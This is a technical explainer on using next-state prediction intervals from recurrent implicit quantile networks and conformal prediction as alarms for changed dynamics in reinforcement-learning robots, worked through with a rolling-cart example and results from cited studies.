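# Next-state prediction intervals as alarms for changed dynamics: quantile networks and conformal prediction

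## What a next-state alarm watches for

A next-state alarm monitors a machine that runs under a learned controller. Before each step, it predicts a range for the machine's next sensor readings. A reading outside that range counts as a sign that something has changed since training. Researchers have tested such alarms mostly in simulation, but also on real robots.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state (for a cart, its position and speed) and chooses an action, and the world moves to a next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A *transition* consists of a state, the action taken and the next state. A *dynamics model* is a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, or from past observations. A *dynamics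 shift* is a change since training in P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s.

In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) list ordinary causes for shifts of this kind, namely mechanical wear, weather and the behaviour of other actors. Even a mild shift can hurt performance. In LunarLander, where a simulated spacecraft has to touch down gently, they changed gravity partway through the flight by too little to cause an immediate crash. The trained policy's average total reward still fell from 213.5 to 100.5.

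An alarm gives time to stop the machine, hand control to a simpler controller, or call a person. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), the alarm halts a robot arm and locks its brakes. Of 180 runs with a fault, 83 became unsafe without the stop and 19 with it, while the share that finished the task fell from 6.7% to 5.6%. Freezing is a poor response for a two-legged robot, so the humanoid in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches from its walking policy to a balancing policy. Under the hardest pushes, its monitor gave a high-confidence warning an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. Neither monitor uses a next-state range, but the responses would be the same if it did.

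### Ordinary states, wrong transitions

Suppose a cart rolls along a corridor and is commanded to advance 10 cm at each step. During training, it has stood at every point in the corridor thousands of times. Then a brake begins to drag, and a 10 cm command moves the cart from 240 cm to only 246 cm. A monitor that checks each position on its own would miss the change, because 246 cm is a familiar position. A monitor that checks transitions can compare 246 cm with the 250 cm expected from the previous position and command, which gives it a 4 cm discrepancy to detect.

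*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) checks individual transitions. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a transition as abnormal if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training.

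Extra load has a similar effect to the dragging brake. A four-legged robot with a heavy pack can hold the same joint angles as one without, but its legs respond differently to the same motor commands. In *CARO*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) compute the gap between a simple rigid-body model of such a robot and its measured joint motion. This gap reflects payloads, pushes and uneven ground. They give it to the policy as an extra input so that the robot can adapt, but don't use it to raise an alarm.

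Faulty sensors can produce wrong transitions even when the world has not changed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) injects nine faults into simulated runs, one of which replaces each reading with one from up to ten steps earlier. Every late reading is a real state from a normal run, so a check on single states does not flag it. Even a check on transitions can be unreliable. With a delay of one step, the cart appears to stand still once, when the fault begins. After that, as long as the cart rolls steadily, each reading is again 10 cm beyond the last, and the fault becomes visible again only when the command changes.

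*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a fault in the observations a sensory anomaly and a change in the dynamics a semantic anomaly. A next-state alarm uses observed transitions, so either kind can set it off, and the alarm alone does not show which kind occurred.

### The cart and its interval

The *prediction region* is the set of next states that count as normal. In one dimension, it is called a *prediction interval*. The region's *coverage* is the probability that the observed next state falls inside it, and a *miss* is an observed next state that falls outside.

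Suppose the cart's corridor has both smooth and rough floor. The dynamics model predicts the next position correctly on average, and its error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The standard deviation is 1 cm on smooth floor and 2 cm on rough floor, where the wheels bounce. A Gaussian variable stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is the predicted position plus or minus 1.96 cm on smooth floor and 3.92 cm on rough floor.

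Now suppose a worn wheel bearing doubles the spread on smooth floor from 1 cm to 2 cm. The interval is still plus or minus 1.96 cm, but that is now only 0.98 standard deviations. A Gaussian variable falls outside that range about 33% of the time, so misses rise from one step in twenty to about one in three.

The worn bearing produces the same spread on smooth floor that is normal on rough floor, so an alarm that did not account for the floor type would have to treat both as faults or neither. Some changes reduce misses. For example, if a new filter in the position sensor halved the spread on smooth floor, misses would almost vanish, and an alarm that responds only to an increase in misses would not go off.

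### False alarms and detection

The *false-alarm rate* is how often the alarm sounds when nothing has changed, and the *detection rate* is how often it sounds when something has. *Detection delay* is the number of steps from the start of the change to the first alarm. Both rates can be measured per step or per episode (one complete run), and the results can differ greatly. If the cart's alarm sounds at every miss, its false-alarm rate is 5% per step. Over a normal episode of 100 steps with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Practical alarms therefore need a rule for combining misses over time.

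If an alarm sounds at every miss, coverage determines only its false-alarm rate per step. If the same cart had a much worse dynamics model, whose errors brought the total spread to 10 cm, its 95% interval would be plus or minus 19.6 cm and its false-alarm rate would still be 5%. But the worn bearing would add very little to that spread, so the miss rate would rise only to about 5.3%. The alarm would be nearly useless despite having the requested coverage. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) mentions the limiting case, a region that contains every possible state. Such a region meets any coverage requirement, but no fault can ever produce a miss.

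Statisticians call this the difference between validity and power. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out that the proof that false alarms stay below the chosen level doesn't depend on how well a detector distinguishes normal from abnormal data. How many anomalies the detector finds does depend on it. Mittag and colleagues ran fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks and set the thresholds on normal data, so that every detector raised false alarms on between 4.2% and 5.1% of normal steps. Yet the fastest detector took 11 steps on average to detect a fault, and the slowest took 225.

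For a fixed model, the designer can trade one kind of error against the other by changing the width of the interval. For the cart on smooth floor, if errors at different steps are independent, the trade looks like this:

| Interval | Misses per step, no fault | Misses per step, spread doubled | Average steps to first miss after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1.64 cm | 10% | 41% | 2.4 |
| ± 1.96 cm | 5% | 33% | 3.1 |
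| ± 2.58 cm | 1% | 20% | 5.1 |
| ± 3.29 cm | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |

The last row may well offer the best trade-off. False alarms are fifty times rarer than at 95% coverage, but the wait for the first miss is about three times as long. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how long the machine can safely run with the fault. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends judging monitors by missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the cost of intervening, rather than by accuracy alone.

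To compare detectors without first choosing a width, researchers give each step a *score*, a number for how badly the observed next state fits the prediction. For the cart, the score can be the distance between the predicted and actual positions. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For the cart with a doubled spread, the AUC is (2/π) · arctan 2, about 0.70. This is modest because most errors are small even with a worn bearing.

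In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, the best of eight detectors reached an AUC of 0.999 for random sensor noise but only 0.70 for late readings. A detector with a good AUC can still be slow to raise an alarm. The detector with the highest average AUC, 0.874, used an ensemble of dynamics models and was also the slowest. Its average delay was 272 steps, in episodes that had only 334 steps left after the fault began. The benchmark set this detector's threshold at its highest score on held-out normal data. Faulty steps scored higher than normal steps at the same point in the run, but they seldom reached that threshold.

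### Randomness and ignorance

A dynamics model's prediction of the next state can be uncertain for two reasons. One is randomness in the world, such as gusts of wind, wheel slip, or the cart bouncing on a rough floor. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more data will not reduce it. The other, called epistemic uncertainty, arises when the model has been trained on too few examples of a situation to predict what usually happens there.

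Marques and Berenson give the example of a car that drives onto an icy road with a model based on normal driving. Lower friction can make the next state vary more than the model predicts. The world has not changed, in the sense that ice has always been slippery, but the model does not cover icy roads.

Having too little data distorts coverage even when the model has the right form. Suppose the cart crossed a patch of tile only three times in training, and its designer estimates the spread there from those three errors. An interval of plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations then covers the next position about 86% of the time on average, not 95%, because three errors often happen to lie close together and make the interval too narrow. Even with no fault, the cart's position falls outside the interval on about 14% of its steps on tile, nearly three times the intended 5%.

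Prashant and colleagues distinguish state-based abnormality, where the agent reaches states that it met too rarely in training or whose outcomes are inherently erratic, from environment-based abnormality, where the transition function itself differs. The operator may want to know about both, but the remedies differ. More driving on tile fixes the cart's lack of experience there, but if a bearing is worn, more driving only collects data from a broken cart.

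### Exchangeability

So far the cart's designer has mostly known the true spread, but in practice the interval has to come from data. A recurrent quantile network can learn the interval directly, or conformal prediction can set its width from held-out normal transitions. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage if the old data and the new observation are *exchangeable*.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Loosely, the sequence is equally likely to appear in any order. The standard example is a shuffled deck of cards turned over one at a time. "Ace, then king" is as likely as "king, then ace", and the tenth card has the same 4 in 52 chance of being an ace as the first. The cards are not independent, since after a first ace the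 chance that the second card is also an ace drops to 3 in 51. Exchangeable variables therefore need not be independent, but a variable's position in the sequence must carry no information about its value.

A moving robot easily breaks that requirement. Suppose the cart rolls for 50 steps over smooth floor and then for 50 over rough floor. A prediction error of more than 5 cm has a chance of about 1.2% at step 80 but less than one in a million at step 3. If a run has such an error at step 80, swapping it with the error at step 3 turns a plausible run into a nearly impossible one, so the sequence is not exchangeable. A designer who sets the interval from the first 50 steps gets 5% misses on the smooth floor and 33% on the rough floor, even though nothing is wrong with the cart.

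*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, gives correlation over time as the reason robot data are not exchangeable. Correlation alone does not break exchangeability, as the cards show. Exchangeability fails when neighbouring steps resemble each other more than distant ones, or when errors grow or shrink as a run goes on. The second pattern is common. When Mittag and colleagues applied their fifteen detectors to runs with no fault, eight gave significantly different scores to the later part of a run than to the earlier part.

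Whole runs can be exchangeable even when the steps within them are not. If the cart starts every run afresh under the same conditions and with the same policy, every ordering of the runs is equally likely. If the designer then installs a policy that prefers the rough floor, the new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, even though neither floor has changed.

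## Recurrent quantile networks: how they work and what they detected

A network can learn the ends of the cart's interval, which are *quantiles*, from recorded runs without assuming that errors are Gaussian. The cart's next position is below its 97.5% quantile 97.5% of the time and below its 2.5% quantile 2.5% of the time, so it lies between them 95% of the time. With the cart at 240 cm on smooth floor and a command to advance 10 cm, the two quantiles are 248.04 cm and 251.96 cm. The recordings contain only one next position for each step, so the network needs a training rule that estimates quantiles from single outcomes.

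### The pinball loss

Training adjusts a network to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. *Quantile regression* uses the *pinball loss*. For a prediction q, an outcome y and a quantile level τ between 0 and 1, the loss is

- τ(y − q) if y is at or above q,
- (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q.

At τ = 0.75, the loss is 0.75 when the outcome is 1 cm above the prediction and 0.25 when it is 1 cm below. Guessing too low is penalised three times as heavily as guessing too high, which pushes the prediction upwards.

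Suppose the cart advances 8, 9, 10, 11 and 14 cm on five steps. The total loss at τ = 0.75 depends on the prediction like this:

| Prediction | 9 cm | 10 cm | 11 cm | 12 cm | 14 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 6.25 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The loss is lowest at 11 cm, the 75% quantile of this sample. Predicting 12 cm instead lowers the loss by 0.75 on the one longer advance but raises it by 0.25 on each of the other four. Predicting 10 cm raises the loss by 0.75 on each of two advances and lowers it by only 0.25 on each of the other three. If the longest advance had been 140 cm, the minimum would still be at 11 cm, but the mean advance would rise from 10.4 to 35.6 cm.

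The same argument works for any continuous distribution. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at or below q. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome is below q and reduces it by τ per unit when the outcome is above q. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)), which simplifies to F(q) − τ. The expected loss falls while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) is above τ, so it is smallest where F(q) = τ, which is the τ-quantile.

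The pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero error, so many programs train with a smoothed version. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) smooths the corner with the Huber loss. The penalty grows with the square of the error for errors smaller than a threshold κ, and linearly beyond it.

This smoothing moves the minimum. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, gives the condition that the new minimum satisfies:

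τ · E[min((Y − q)⁺, κ)] = (1 − τ) · E[min((q − Y)⁺, κ)]

Here E is the average over outcomes Y, and (·)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The pinball loss only counts outcomes on each side of q, whereas the smoothed loss also weights them by their distance from q, up to a cap of κ. The solution approaches the quantile as κ shrinks to zero and the expectile as κ grows. Expectiles generalize the mean in the same way that quantiles generalize the median. In the sample of five advances, κ = 3 cm moves the minimum from 11 to 11.5 cm.

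The shift can seriously reduce the coverage of a 95% interval. If errors are Gaussian, the smoothed interval covers about 94% of outcomes when κ is a tenth of their standard deviation, 89% when κ equals it, and 84% when κ is very large. ChainerRL, a reinforcement-learning library, sets κ to 1 by default. If the cart's designer recorded positions in metres and the errors had a standard deviation of 1 cm, this κ would be a hundred times the standard deviation. The "95%" interval would then miss about 16% of normal steps, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

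### The quantile level as an input

An ordinary quantile network has one output for each level that the designer chose in advance. Dabney and colleagues' *implicit quantile network* instead takes the level τ, a number between 0 and 1, as an input along with the state, and returns the corresponding quantile. During training, a new τ is drawn at random each time and used in both the input and the loss.

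The network turns the quantile level τ into 64 cosine waves, cos(πiτ) for i from 0 to 63. A small layer with trained weights converts them into a list of numbers as long as the network's internal description of the state. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the remaining layers convert the product into a quantile. Multiplication makes the effect of τ depend on the state, so the gap between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles can be wider in some states than in others. For the cart, the gap should be twice as wide on rough floor as on smooth floor.

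The same network can also generate sample outcomes if τ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. There is then a 30% chance that τ is below 0.3, and so a 30% chance that the output is below the predicted 30% quantile. The same holds at every other level, so the outputs follow the predicted distribution. These samples are only as accurate as the predicted quantiles, and the design does not even guarantee that a higher τ gives a higher output.

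Dabney and colleagues used their network to predict an agent's total future reward in Atari games. Predicting sensor readings requires a model of how the readings change over time. In *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021), Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues combined a quantile network with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, for general forecasting. Danesh and Fern used a similar combination the same year to detect changed dynamics.

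### The design of RIQN

Danesh and Fern's *recurrent implicit quantile network*, or RIQN, predicts the next observation from the observations so far. It uses a separate network for each feature, which is a single number in the observation, such as a position or a joint angle. The memory is a gated recurrent unit, which controls how much of its stored summary is kept and how much is overwritten at each step. The unit has 64 memory cells, with one layer of 64 neurons before it and two after it. A skip connection lets information bypass the memory.

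RIQN can predict several steps ahead by drawing samples of the next observation, feeding them back in as if they were real, and drawing again. A network trained only on real observations can do badly at this, because small errors in its predictions produce inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Scheduled sampling* is meant to prevent this by feeding the network real observations early in training and increasingly its own predictions later. The guide to Danesh and Fern's code, *recurrent implicit quantile networks*, gives a linear and an exponential schedule for the change.

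They trained five such models and drew eight samples from each. In tests with 4, 8, 32 and 128 samples, four did worse than eight, and more than eight brought no clear benefit.

Their code also has a problem that matters to anyone who wants to reuse it. The recurrent quantile network in *models.py* receives random levels as inputs, but its loss uses a fixed grid of levels instead. With eight samples, the grid is 0, 1/8 and so on up to 7/8, whichever levels the network received. Each input level is paired with each grid level equally often, so on average the network is trained on the loss for level 0.4375 at every input level. A network that minimised this loss would ignore its level input and always return a value near the median, so its interval would have no width.

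The published results may well have come from a different class. This one lacks the first layer and the skip connection, and Danesh and Fern's example commands select a second version of the recurrent model. Eight samples also did better than four in the published results, which suggests that the samples varied, since extra identical samples would not have helped.

### Actions are not an input

Both *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* and Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, describe RIQN as predicting from observed states alone. It therefore does not learn the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) themselves. It learns how the machine moves when a particular policy is driving it:

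P(s′ | h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · P(s′ | s, a)

Here h is the history of observations up to the current state s, and π(a | h) is the probability that the policy chooses action a after that history.

If the policy always takes the same action in the same situation, leaving the action out of the network's input loses little information. The cart's policy always commands 10 cm, so the network can learn to expect 10 cm. But if the designer installs a more cautious policy that commands 6 cm, the cart will stop 4 cm short of the prediction at every step. The alarm will then sound even though the cart and the floor have not changed.

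A policy that acts at random causes the opposite problem. Suppose the cart's policy picks 10 cm or 6 cm with equal probability. Starting from 240 cm, both 250 cm and 246 cm are then normal, so the prediction interval of a model without actions has to include both. When a dragging brake turns a 10 cm command into a 6 cm advance, the cart arrives at 246 cm and the model raises no alarm. A model that received the command as input would predict 250 cm.

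So any coverage that RIQN achieves applies to a policy and an environment together. The network in *models.py* partly separates the two, since it has one output per action and uses the action to select an output. The file *anomaly_detection.py* also scores predictions that depend on the first action. Both work only with a short list of possible actions, such as the engines LunarLander can fire.

### Coverage of the learned intervals

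A user gets a 95% interval from an implicit quantile network by requesting the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. If the cart's network has learned well, it returns 248.04 and 251.96 cm on smooth floor. Using the smallest and largest of eight random samples instead would give only 78% coverage, even if the samples were perfect, because a new outcome is equally likely to rank in any of nine positions among them and only seven of those lie inside the range.

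The same counting shows why learned quantiles carry no guarantee when data are limited. In the previous section, the cart had crossed a patch of tile only three times. With three outcomes, the pinball loss is smallest at the lowest outcome for the 2.5% level and at the highest for the 97.5% level, so the fitted interval covers all three. But a fourth crossing is equally likely to rank in any of four places among the outcomes, and two of those places lie outside the interval, so average coverage on new crossings is 50%. With 20 past crossings, it is 90%. The Gaussian formula did better with three crossings, at 86%, because it assumed the right shape for the distribution.

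A real network shares what it learns between situations, so experience on other floors may make its predictions on tile better or worse. There is no general formula for how far coverage then falls short of 95%. Dabney and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable training, quantile regression converges to the true quantile in the limit, but the error of their own network depends on its size and the amount of training. Conformal prediction can correct a learned interval with held-out data, as the next section explains.

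Checking several features at once can also make misses common on normal steps. LunarLander's observation has eight features: two coordinates, two velocities, an angle, a rotation speed and a contact reading for each leg. If each has a correct 95% interval and their errors are independent, the chance that all eight fall inside is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. An alarm that counts a miss whenever any feature is outside its interval would therefore count about a third of normal steps as misses. With 30 features, it would count almost four fifths of them.

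Features are seldom independent, and joint coverage depends on how they are related. With eight features, it can range from 60%, if no two ever leave their intervals at the same time, to 95%, if all eight always leave together. The designer can guarantee at least 95% however the features are related by splitting the permitted 5% equally among them, which gives each interval 99.375% coverage. For Gaussian errors, that means widening each interval from ±1.96 to about ±2.73 standard deviations. The network must then estimate the 0.31% and 99.69% quantiles, which takes many more examples because only about one normal outcome in 320 falls beyond each end.

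Wider intervals still don't show which combinations of readings are normal. When the cart moves farther than expected, its speed reading is usually high too. A long advance with a low speed reading would be suspicious, yet each value could fall within its own interval. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* challenges the common assumption that the features of the next state are independent given the current state and action. Its proposed models generate the features one at a time, so each prediction can depend on the features already generated.

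### RIQN's alarm does not use an interval

Danesh and Fern based their alarm on the average L1 distance between the samples and the observation, rather than on 95% intervals. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all features. They used this average as the score for CUSUM, a rule that adds up excess scores over time and sounds an alarm when the total passes a limit.

For one feature on one kind of floor, the average distance works much like an interval, since a larger error always gives a higher score. The two differ when the normal amount of randomness varies. On rough floor, the samples are widely scattered, so even an observation exactly in the middle is some distance from most of them. With many samples from a perfect model, that observation scores as high as an error of about 1.5 cm on smooth floor.

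If the cart's designer set one limit on this score so that 5% of normal steps on smooth floor exceeded it, about 48% of normal steps on rough floor would exceed it too. With a limit on the plain prediction error set the same way, 33% of normal steps on rough floor would exceed it. Only 5% of normal steps on either floor would fall outside the network's own 95% interval. RIQN learns how much randomness to expect, but the average distance doesn't adjust for it, so normal steps score higher in noisy situations. This may have contributed to RIQN's false alarms.

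### The 2021 experiment

Danesh and Fern tested RIQN in seven simulated environments. Three were classic control tasks: Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and LunarLander. The other four, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, simulated legged robots. Each benchmark provided 10,000 normal trajectories and 1,000 with a fault.

Aljaafari and colleagues describe eight types of fault. Four affected the sensors: random noise, shutdown, miscalibration and slow drift. The other four affected the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and changes to the agent's body. The results below are for predictions one step ahead.

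| Environment | AUC, sensor faults | AUC, dynamics faults | Delay in steps, sensor / dynamics | False-alarm rate per step, sensor / dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1.00 | 0.83 | 3.4 / 4.2 | 9% / 9% |
| CartPole | 0.98 | 0.84 | 5.1 / 3.6 | 17% / 16% |
| LunarLander | 1.00 | 0.82 | 5.1 / 6.7 | 7% / 8% |
| Ant | 1.00 | 0.78 | 4.6 / 2.6 | 11% / 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00 | 0.83 | 7.3 / 2.7 | 12% / 10% |
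| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.84 | 4.1 / 5.2 | 12% / 12% |
| Walker2D | 0.74 | 0.87 | 4.5 / 4.4 | 12% / 11% |

Sensor faults were nearly always easy to tell from normal operation. The exception was Walker2D, where a random forest, a much simpler model that came last on sensor faults everywhere else, scored 0.996. The four models rank in roughly the reverse of their usual order there, so their scores may have been entered in the wrong order.

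Dynamics faults were harder to detect, with an average AUC of 0.83, and this result matters more for an alarm meant to notice changed dynamics. The short delays for both kinds of fault are less impressive given the false-alarm rates. In CartPole, the alarm sounded on 17% of normal steps. An alarm that sounded at random on 17% of steps would take about six steps on average to go off, while RIQN took 5.1 steps to respond to a sensor fault. In LunarLander, where the false-alarm rate was 7%, the random alarm would take about 14 steps and RIQN again took 5.1. The comparison is rough because CUSUM alarms tend to cluster, and a clustered random alarm would take longer to go off.

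Danesh and Fern themselves considered false-alarm rates of around 10% far too high for practical use. At that rate, a machine making ten decisions a second would raise a false alarm about once a second. They wanted rates orders of magnitude lower and doubted that tuning CUSUM would be enough.

#### What helped

To test the value of a probabilistic model, Danesh and Fern compared RIQN with a recurrent network that makes a single prediction. Averaged over the seven environments, the AUC on dynamics faults was 0.83 for RIQN, 0.78 for the single-prediction network and 0.77 for the random forest, which has no memory. A variant of RIQN that averaged its samples between steps, instead of following each one, reached 0.82. Danesh and Fern thought that RIQN's more varied samples helped to separate normal from abnormal steps, but on dynamics faults its advantage over this variant was only 0.01.

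A more direct test of RIQN's memory was to replace it with a fixed window of past observations. The AUC over all faults fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant. The version without memory still scored lower after a reasonable effort to tune it.

Using five models instead of one raised the AUC in every environment, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Five models also provide five times as many samples, but going beyond eight samples had made little difference, so the gain probably came from differences between the models' predictions. Networks trained separately tend to make different mistakes where data are scarce, so an ensemble can partly compensate for the errors of a single network.

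Predicting further ahead usually made detection worse, with sensor drift as the main exception. If the cart's position sensor drifts by 0.2 cm per step, the drift adds 0.2 cm to each one-step error, which normally varies by 1 cm. Over ten steps, the drift adds 2 cm, while the normal variation grows to only about 3.2 cm if the errors are independent. The drift is then easier to detect because it has grown from a fifth of the normal variation to almost two thirds.

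A sensor shutdown, by contrast, is evident immediately, and a longer horizon only spreads the evidence over several steps. One-step predictions worked slightly better for dynamics faults. Longer horizons also delayed the alarm by roughly their own length, without reducing false alarms.

### Later tests of RIQN

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haider and colleagues retested RIQN against their own detector, PEDM, an ensemble of networks that predicts the next state from the current state and action. On Danesh and Fern's benchmarks, the two tied for the best AUC. On four new environments with altered dynamics, such as different gravity or scaled body velocities, RIQN did significantly worse, and PEDM beat the other detectors in almost every case.

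Memory clearly helped RIQN, but PEDM, which has no memory, did equally well on the same benchmarks using only the current state and action. RIQN may have used its memory partly to infer what the policy was doing. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether this is true.

Other researchers have questioned the reliance on prediction errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* argues that faults whose effects are correlated over time may barely alter any single transition, and later benchmarks include such faults. Aljaafari and colleagues write that existing prediction-error methods cannot capture correlations across several steps. This criticism applies more to PEDM than to RIQN, which has a memory and can compare predictions over longer horizons.

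Leblanc (2025) used a quantile network for planning instead of alarms, training it to predict the distribution of next states so that a controller could plan its actions. Haider and colleagues retested RIQN as an alarm but measured only AUC, which depends on how the scores rank and not on where the alarm limit is set. Their retest therefore provides no new evidence on the false-alarm rates that Danesh and Fern found too high, or on how often an observation falls between RIQN's 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

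## Conformal prediction around a dynamics model

A quantile network's interval can be too narrow without anyone noticing. *Conformal prediction* measures a trained model's errors on normal transitions that were not used in training, and sets the width of the interval from those errors. It works with any dynamics model and requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

### Setting the threshold

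The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some normal transitions out of training as a *calibration set*. Let n be the number of transitions in this set and α the miss rate that the designer will accept, such as 0.05. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the dynamics model on the other transitions, then stop changing it.
2. Predict the next state for each calibration transition and compute its score, such as the absolute error.
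3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new state and action, accept every next state that scores no higher than the threshold. These states form the prediction region.

Suppose the cart's designer holds out 99 steps on smooth floor. With α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 2.04 cm, the interval is the predicted position plus or minus 2.04 cm.

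A small α requires a large calibration set. With 18 calibration errors and α = 0.05, the threshold would be the 19th smallest error, which does not exist, so the region has to include every possible state. The designer needs at least 19 errors for α = 0.05 and at least 999 for α = 0.001.

The calibration transitions have to be separate from the training data because a network fits its training data more closely than new data. If the cart's network had memorised its training steps, its errors on them would be close to zero, and a threshold based on those errors would make almost every new step a miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe full conformal prediction, which needs no split but retrains the model for every candidate next state. This is impractical for a neural network that has to make a prediction at every step.

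### Why the coverage holds

Call the calibration scores S₁ to Sₙ and the new transition's score Sₙ₊₁, and suppose that no two are equal.

1. The calibration transitions and the new transition are exchangeable, and the same fixed formula turns each of them into a score, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. **This is the only line that uses exchangeability.**
2. Sₙ₊₁ is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores. The chance that its rank is k or lower is k/(n + 1).
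3. Its rank is k or lower exactly when it does not exceed the threshold. If Sₙ₊₁ is below the kth smallest calibration score, at most k − 1 calibration scores are lower than it. If it is above, at least k are lower.
4. Coverage is therefore k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration errors, coverage is exactly 95/100. Rounding up adds at most 1/(n + 1) to coverage. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same upper limit. Ties between scores can only raise coverage.

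The proof requires the calibration transitions and the new one to be exchangeable with each other. It doesn't depend on the model's accuracy or the source of its training data, which could be a simulator or runs by a different policy. One way to get exchangeable transitions is to take a random step from each of 99 normal runs, then check a random step from a new run under the same policy and conditions. An alarm that checks every step of a single run is a harder case, because successive steps depend on each other.

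Even with exchangeable data, a designer can invalidate the guarantee by using the calibration set twice. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of training two models and keeping the one with the smaller calibration errors. Those errors may be small partly by luck, in which case the threshold will be too low for new data.

### Coverage with one calibration set

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, but the cart runs with only one. If errors on smooth floor are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a threshold of 2.04 cm gives 95.9% coverage. A different set of 99 calibration steps might have produced a threshold of 1.70 cm and only 91.1% coverage. About one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold that low or lower.

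When the scores are independent and continuous, the true coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. To see why, let F(t) be the probability that a normal score is at or below t, which is the coverage of a threshold set at t. Applying F to each calibration score gives n independent numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage is the kth smallest of these numbers, which has the Beta distribution above.

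For n = 99, this is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. True coverage lies between about 90% and 98% in 95% of calibration sets, so the cart's false-alarm rate per step could be from about 2% to 10%. For n = 999, the distribution is Beta(950, 50), with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and coverage lies between 93.6% and 96.3% in 95% of sets.

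A designer who wants more assurance that one particular calibration set will give the intended coverage can set the interval's half-width to a higher-ranked error. With 99 errors, the 95th smallest gives less than 95% coverage in about 44% of calibration sets, and the 98th smallest does so in 4%. On smooth floor, moving from the 95th to the 98th would typically widen the interval from about ±2.0 cm to ±2.3 cm.

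The miss rate varies most, relative to its target, when the threshold is very strict. With 999 errors and α = 0.001, the threshold is the largest error in the set, and in one set out of twenty the true miss rate is more than three times the target. These figures also require independent scores. Exchangeability alone guarantees the average miss rate, but not how close the miss rates from individual calibration sets are to that average.

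### Scores for next states

Any score that the designer fixes beforehand gives the same average coverage. What the score changes is the shape of the region, and so which faults cause misses. For a predicted next state ŷ and an observed next state y, four common choices are:

- **Absolute error**, |y − ŷ|, which gives an interval of the same width everywhere.
- **Scaled error**, |y − ŷ| / σ, where σ is the spread that the model expects for this state and action. The interval is wider where σ is larger.
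- **Largest scaled error**, the maximum of |yⱼ − ŷⱼ| / σⱼ over the features j, which gives a box.
- **Ellipsoidal distance**, √((y − ŷ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − ŷ)), where the matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Statisticians call it the Mahalanobis distance, and its region is an ellipsoid.

Suppose half of the cart's calibration steps are on smooth floor, with a spread of 1 cm, and half on rough floor, with a spread of 2 cm. With a large calibration set, the absolute error gives a threshold of about 3.3 cm. The scaled error gives 1.96, or ±1.96 cm on smooth floor and ±3.92 cm on rough. Both have 95% coverage overall, but a worn bearing that doubles the spread has different effects on them:

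| | Absolute error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal misses, smooth floor | 0.1% | 5% |
| Normal misses, rough floor | 10% | 5% |
| Misses with worn bearing, smooth floor | 10% | 33% |
| Misses with worn bearing, rough floor | 41% | 33% |

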